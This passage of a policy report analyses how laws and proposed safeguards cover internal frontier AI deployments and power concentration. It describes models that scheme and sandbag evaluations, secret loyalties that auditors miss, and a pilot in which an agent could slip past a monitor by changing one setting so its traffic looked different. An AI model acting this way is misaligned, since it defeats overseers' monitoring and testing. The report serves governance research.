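Unclear scope is one of three gaps that Kwon and Casper find in all four frameworks. Another is that regulators check at fixed points while internal systems keep changing. Suppose a company assesses a model in January. In February, it trains the model further every day, connects it to new tools and gives it a larger role in the work. Each change is small enough that the company's own criteria require no new disclosure. By March, the model may have very different capabilities without anyone outside the company knowing.

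The EU's Code of Practice reduces this problem by tying updates to events, such as access to additional tools. But a company must reassess its model only when it has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have "materially undermined" its earlier safety case, and the company makes that judgement. A long series of minor changes could pass without a reassessment.

Regulators also do not know which internal systems exist. To show that the law covers a model, a regulator may need to know its training compute or how it is used, but the regulator cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. Officials can learn from New York's register which developers to ask, but not what those developers are running. The EU goes further by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ operations. Whether this duty extends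 to a model that will never go on sale depends, again, on the scope of the Act. The level of a compute threshold also affects which models are covered. Kwon and Casper illustrate the federal bill with a system trained with 10²⁶ operations, but by Kaplan's account most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less.

Regulators who receive a company's report still have to trust the company, because both state laws require summaries, not the underlying test data. Even an accurate summary can hide how close a company is to a threshold, as the public version of Anthropic's August risk report did.

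### Whether the definitions cover people gaining power

Even if companies complied perfectly, the authorities would learn only about the kinds of risk that the laws define. Under SB 53, according to ETO's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model will play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in damage. Because the definition includes use as well as deployment, it covers internal systems. But a company could secretly outcompete a whole industry, or make a government dependent on it, without injuring anyone or damaging anything. A violent coup might meet the threshold, but only because of the casualties.

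Kwon and Casper note that SB 53 also targets the loss of human control, and that the federal bill would have evaluators look for scheming. These American texts therefore best cover the case in which an AI system accumulates power. They poorly cover cases in which a company or a small group does, because an executive whose AI system obeys every order has not lost control of it.

The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader, covering risks that arise from foreseeable negative effects on "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The European Commission's *Recital 110* page adds effects on "democratic processes" and mentions risks from models that train other models. A concentration of power that disabled elections or courts would fit this wording, whoever held the power.

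A company could still object that the definition requires a risk that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which fits a model that other businesses build products on better than one that never leaves its developer. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Future of Life Institute, *Article 2*), and some of the coup scenarios involve such systems.

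Where the Act does apply, the Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, so a company must test for it. The results would help a regulator judge how fast AI might progress, but not who stands to gain power from it. The Code also lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company would be judging whether its own growing influence is acceptable. Incident reports are unlikely to reveal that influence, because the Act defines a serious incident as one involving deaths, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or harm to property or the environment, and a company could gain a great deal of influence without causing any of these.

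### What other industries do before a product is sold

Governments regulate some dangerous products long before anyone sells them. Stix and colleagues looked at industries including nuclear reactors, experimental aircraft, drugs and medical devices. They focused on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, which they thought were most like AI because the harm they cause can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. Their examples include US permits for testing unregistered pesticides and limits on test-marketing new chemicals. Across these industries, they found that developers must evaluate and reduce risks under official oversight, share safety-critical information with selected recipients and restrict who may use the material. Kwon and Casper add that American nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies submit trial protocols before testing.

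These precedents show that a government can have good reason to inspect something that is not yet a product. A company needs permission to test a new pesticide, even before selling any, because the test itself can do harm. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that can break into another company's servers during an evaluation.

The analogy is weaker for setting limits. Officials can weigh a chemical or measure a test field, but a developer can run as many copies of an AI model as its chips allow. Developers may also alter an internal model every day, whereas a pesticide remains the same compound throughout its trial. And a chemical company normally has to sell a pesticide to profit from it, so it must eventually show regulators its test results. An AI company can profit from internal use alone and may never apply to sell anything.

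The precedents are limited in a more basic way for power accumulation, because permits for pesticides and chemicals protect people and the environment from exposure but don't limit how powerful the permit holder becomes. Competition law and bank ownership rules are closer to doing that, but neither comes from the safety-critical industries that Stix and colleagues list.

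## Proposed safeguards and the objections to them

Current law tends to apply to internal systems late and does little to address who gains power from them. Stix and colleagues propose that companies govern internal use themselves, through a procedure that begins before any employee can use a new system. They compare it to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where every layer has holes but a threat must get through all of them. They address their proposals to companies to keep their scope narrow, and they accept that governments may have to intervene later.

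### The Apollo framework as a procedure

Three documents govern the process. The frontier safety policy, extended to internal systems, sets tripwires, which are test results that require the company to take precautions. An internal usage policy lists which people and which other AI systems may use a model, and for what. An oversight framework specifies who enforces the other two and what they may inspect and disclose.

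An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff does the daily work. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, preferably made up of outside experts, takes the decisions. They work together as follows:

1. The team tests a new system before internal use, with help from outside experts, and applies the precautions that the safety policy requires.
2. The team sends the board its results and a system card. The board can ask for further tests.
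3. The board decides whether the company may use the system at all. If so, it writes the usage policy.
4. The team then gives access to the approved people and AI systems.
5. The board shares selected information with those staff and with government agencies.
6. The team keeps testing the system, while the board reviews usage, audits permissions and checks for unusual activity.

Companies and governments would also agree on disaster resilience plans in advance. Before using an AI system internally, a company would write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe in its particular role. An incident that undermined this argument would trigger the plan. Ideally, a government agency would hold the plan, investigate the cause of the incident and request remedies.

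### Which measures address scheming and which address power

Most of the testing is for scheming. Stix and colleagues prioritise it because a scheming system could deliberately do badly on tests of other dangerous abilities, making those results unreliable. They expect that companies will later also have to test whether their safeguards would work against a scheming system that earlier tests had missed. If a system triggers a tripwire, the company could limit how much critical code it writes on its own, or require several people to authorise its use.

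The framework's main safeguard against power accumulation is targeted transparency, which means sharing information with chosen recipients rather than the public. A government agency would receive the test results, system card and usage policy, so it would know what the system can do, how dangerous it is and who can use it. The agency could veto some decisions when the stakes are high. In return, companies might get electricity, better physical security or faster permits.

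Stix and colleagues also suggest "coup evaluations", which would test whether a system is able and inclined to help with a coup, but they leave the design to future research. Testing inclination may not work, because plotters might have access to a helpful-only version even if the version with safeguards refuses. A model with a secret loyalty might also refuse everyone except the person it serves, and outside auditors would probably miss that loyalty, as in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. Testing ability looks more useful, because plotters gain little from a model that cannot do the work.

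### Who controls the safeguard

The company writes the safety policy, chooses the tripwires, employs the team and appoints the board, so an executive who wanted power would control many of the safeguards meant to stop them. Stix and colleagues partly concede this, noting that an external board is only as strong as its protection from people who can overrule or disband it. They cite OpenAI, whose directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. As an alternative, they suggest a board of officials from government agencies, whom a chief executive could not dismiss.

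A government board creates a different danger, though this is an inference from the design and not a published criticism. Officials who wanted power for themselves would receive private reports on the most capable systems and have a say in who used them. If the government also supplied the company's electricity and permits, each side would have reasons to protect the other. The framework includes an anonymous whistleblower channel run by an independent third party, but the reports go on to the board and selected agencies. The channel therefore offers little help to an employee who suspects both the company and the government. Sending the same information to several agencies and a legislative committee would be safer, but would lead to more leaks.

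Stix and colleagues want the usage policy to narrow access as systems become more capable. This makes sense as protection against theft and careless use, but another inferred objection is that it also creates the small privileged group with which their own scenarios of power accumulation begin. Regular reviews by the board would help, provided that the reviewers see the logs directly rather than relying on the group's account.

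Stix and colleagues would tell the public that a board exists and what the general procedures are, but very little about the systems themselves. This is partly to avoid encouraging a race, since a company that learned of a rival's lead might cut corners to catch up. But voters, journalists and customers cannot object to a lead they do not know about. The worry about racing is a good reason to withhold technical results, but not the rough number of people with access. A rival could learn almost nothing from that number about how to build the system.

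### Four categories of disclosure

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) turns the general call for transparency into a list of questions. The questions also cover released models that the company uses for sensitive work such as AI research, because otherwise a company could avoid disclosing its internal use of a model by releasing it.

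- **Capabilities:** How does the internal model differ from public ones, how does it score on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to running such models?
- **Usage:** What work does it do, does it run unsupervised for minutes or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- **Safety mitigations:** What monitors and controls are in place, and has anyone tried to defeat them?
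- **Governance:** Which uses are forbidden, how does the company respond to worrying behaviour, and roughly how many employees have access, at what level of seniority?

The question about who has access is the most directly relevant to power accumulation. If a company reported that only four people, including the chief executive, had access to its strongest model, a regulator would know whose use of it to examine.

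Charnock and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Computing figures could reveal a company's research strategy or an unannounced training run. News that a developer was moving computing power to internal use could push its rivals to do the same. Testing takes effort, and some of the tests may soon be too easy to distinguish the best models. Charnock and colleagues would give the public summaries and show regulators or auditors the details in confidence. Information about how models are related could become public after a short delay. They admit that a company's reputation could still suffer if regulators dislike what they find, but argue that companies benefit from finding such problems early.

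These replies address leaks better than dishonesty, because the company still answers the questions itself. In his September essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that his company's long risk reports have the same weakness, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

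### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessment puts independent assessors inside the company with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026), a paper led by GovAI, sets out how it could work. Apollo Research backed the idea the same month, noting that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose long before any test of a finished model.

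Such access revealed a gap in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents during a pilot in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring system, which watched only traffic that it identified as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An agent could avoid the monitor by changing a single setting so that its traffic looked like something else. METR said that this would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The pilot was about misbehaving agents, but an employee who wanted to run an agent unobserved could presumably have used the same gap.

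A second assessment, at OpenAI after the break-in, was more limited. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site. They could not query the model involved, and OpenAI could redact almost anything not already public.

Charnock and colleagues want future assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Companies could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrass them. Serious concerns would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety and then to the board. Escalation to a government would come later, because companies might not volunteer if evaluators could report them to the state. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has begun working with them.

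Evaluators may overhear trade secrets or see systems outside their remit. Companies can limit this with managed devices, supervised access and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. With strict enough rules, evaluators might pose less risk than ordinary employees, who can often move straight to a rival. Assessments also take up staff time, and few organisations are qualified to do them. Evaluators who stay for years may grow too friendly with their hosts, so Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review their findings.

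The risk of embarrassment is harder to manage, because a company that volunteers for scrutiny may suffer for what evaluators find, while one that refuses keeps its problems private. One proposed remedy is a clause that lets a company withdraw before publication, but this would defeat much of the purpose of the scrutiny. A legal requirement would treat companies more equally. Illinois's SB 315 already requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, although a yearly compliance audit provides much less scrutiny than having evaluators continuously present.

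For power accumulation, the main problem with the recommended minimum is its scope. It covers monitoring internal agents, restricting them and aligning models, all of which address what AI systems might do rather than what their owners might do with them. Company governance appears only in an appendix of possible extensions.

### A wait before a model helps to build its successor

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that safety work needed time to catch up with capabilities. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Amodei rejected a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

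Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026) reports in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the wait could be 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later. Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

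A rough calculation shows how much a wait would slow a company down. Suppose that a new model would let researchers work s times as fast as they do with the old one. During a wait of W days they carry on with the old model, so they lose

delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

A 90-day wait sets research back by 15 days if the new model makes research 20% faster, and by 45 days if it doubles the speed. Anthropic's 14-day wait would set research back by about two days in the first case and seven in the second. The rule therefore causes little delay for routine upgrades and more for large jumps. If each model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait would also allow at most four new models a year, even if training took no time.

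The delay puts a company at a disadvantage when its rivals do not wait, which may explain why Anthropic's own limit is so much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the six-week postponement "very substantial". Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how much the delay will hurt the company in the long term.

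Two further objections are inferences from the proposal. A company that trains its model a little every day may never produce an obviously new one, so the law would have to define when the waiting period starts. The limit applies only to AI research, so during the wait the rule would not stop an executive from using the model to plan a takeover of another industry, influence an election or write hacking tools.

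### Releasing the model first

Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, supports the wait but wants the public to have access to the model during that time. Under his amendment, no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use the original model for at least 90 days. He thinks this would reveal alignment problems, alert governments and the public to what AI can do, and prevent power from concentrating in the leading company.

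Otherwise, he expects the gap between companies' internal and public models to grow. When progress speeds up, the same delay in months means a larger difference in capability. Releasing a model also takes work that doesn't advance research, such as building safeguards, negotiating with cloud providers and teaching the model to make presentations. Companies may also fear a political backlash if each release threatens more jobs, whereas internal research attracts less attention.

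The obvious risk is that a public model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Patel would give companies time to add safeguards before release. He argues that a model still too dangerous for the public is certainly too dangerous to build the next generation. He reasons that the problems a company must solve before release are among those it must solve before trusting a model to develop its successor.

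This reply is strong when the concern is scheming but weaker when it is misuse. If a company cannot tell whether its model is sabotaging a task, it should not let the model train a successor. But a public model must also resist misuse by millions of strangers, some of whom will try thousands of ways around its safeguards. For internal use, a company can vet its researchers and keep the model off the internet. A model could therefore be safe enough for supervised research but not for general release.

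Patel would also let the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up. That is a sensible precaution, but it would hide from the public the ability that matters most to an intelligence explosion. The company's staff would still use the full version, so part of the gap between internal and public AI would remain.

### One executive with a private model

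The table compares the proposals on a single case, assuming that the company follows the rules. In this case, an executive and a few researchers have sole access to a new model and intend to keep it that way.

| Proposal | Who would learn of it | When | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo framework | The internal team and the board, then perhaps a government agency | Before first use | Refuse or restrict use; the agency might have a veto |
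| Four disclosure categories | Regulators, with a summary for the public | At the next periodic report, perhaps three months later | Ask questions and use any legal powers they already have |
| Embedded assessments | Evaluators, if access is within their scope, and later the public | During the work, with a public report each quarter | Publish, or alert the board |
| Waiting period | Nobody, unless someone checks compliance | No fixed time | Delay the model's use in AI research |
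| Public release first | Everyone | At least 90 days before it may help build a successor | Test it, use it and prepare for its effects |

The Apollo framework acts earliest, and public release does the most to end the executive's advantage. Both depend heavily on the executive's cooperation. The internal team cannot test a model it hasn't been told about. The release rule applies only if the group wants to build a successor, so it would not affect a group that only wanted to use the model for business or politics. Embedded evaluators could also miss the model, because they have the same access as the company's own risk assessors, who may not know about it.

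Hiding a whole frontier model would be difficult, since training one takes many people and chips. It would be easier to hide a private version of a known model, with its safeguards removed and its logging switched off. To find that version, someone would have to compare the official list of users with records of what was running on the company's chips. Embedded evaluators could do this if their agreement covered governance and gave them the raw records, and if they could report their findings to someone the executive did not control.
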